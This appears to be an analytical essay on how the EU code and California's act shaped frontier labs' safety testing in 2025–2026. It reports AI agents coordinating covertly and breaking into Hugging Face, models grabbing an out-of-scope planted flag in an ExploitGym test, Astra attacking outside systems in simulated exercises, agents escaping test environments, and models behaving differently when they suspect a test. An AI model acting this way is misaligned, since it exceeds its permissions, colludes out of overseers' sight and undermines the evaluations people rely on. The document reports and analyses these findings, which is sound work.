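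The dates of company frameworks can also give the false impression that the European code prompted them. The versions that the Future of Life Institute listed in November 2025 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all date from April to September 2025, around the time the code appeared. But a list of current versions will always have recent dates if companies revise their policies every year. Stelling and colleagues link the 12 frameworks they studied to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary promises.

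As of July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are outside California's reach, had published no dangerous-capability tests for their newest models, as one would expect if the act had pushed American companies to publish. However, the American companies also had earlier frameworks, government customers and more press attention in the United States, which might also explain the difference.

Mistral is based in France and signed the European code, but it hadn't published any such tests for Mistral Large 3 either. It may have sent results to the AI Office, or the model may fall outside the systemic-risk rules.

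The best evidence that a law influenced the choice of what to test is OpenAI's treatment of manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it decided that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices match the European code and California's act, includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. The European code also lists manipulation as one of its four risks, but California's act doesn't include it among its catastrophic risks.

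Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework mentioned weapons, cyber, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By September 2026 the company was reporting its influence-campaign tests under that framework, though it may have run similar tests earlier for its own reasons. OpenAI's capability assessment for Astra still covers only the three abilities in its Preparedness Framework. The same European rule seems to have changed both companies' policies, but only Anthropic's published tests can be linked to it.

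### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The agents had been working on very difficult tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and its Astra card on 3 September, so they show what the company reported before and after studying the incident.

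The clearest addition is a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The model has to break into one program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI hid a second flag in the software that runs the test. This flag is easier to reach, but retrieving it is outside the assignment. A well-aligned model should not retrieve it, no matter how often it fails at the assigned task.

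On this test, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for Astra. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3% of attempts, so it usually failed at it without cheating. The test counts as an alignment test, even though the task is hacking and a security breach inspired it, because nobody is trying to defeat the model.

OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on copies of this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also warns that the test has only two planted targets. The result was less reassuring in a related test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. With a clearer ban on internet access,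 it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so those attacks may not predict what it would do in the real world. Good results are also uncertain, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Mowshowitz thinks some of Astra's "better aligned" behaviour may be a warning sign.

OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for plans to contact other agents, and found speculation about doing so in 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and under 4% of Astra's. It added alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. The number of pages on alignment and monitorability tripled between the two cards, but the incident can't explain all of that growth, because Astra's hacking ability also required stronger protection against a misaligned model and its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI explicitly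 links only some of the new tests to the break-in.

The break-in therefore explains growth in alignment testing better than growth in attack testing. The export controls on Fable 5 a month earlier affected security more directly, since Anthropic built a filter against the jailbreak technique involved. Prompt injection testing appears to have developed more gradually. OpenAI began asking testers to try prompt injection when it launched a product that reads web pages, before the attacks on its later browser agent, so the new exposure to web content may have influenced testing more than any single incident.

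California sued OpenAI months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

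These cases came too late to explain the September tests, but they could affect later ones. A company may look negligent in court if it never tested for a foreseeable failure, but publishing a failure rate of 48% could also help a plaintiff. If both risks are large, companies could do more safety testing while publishing shorter system cards.
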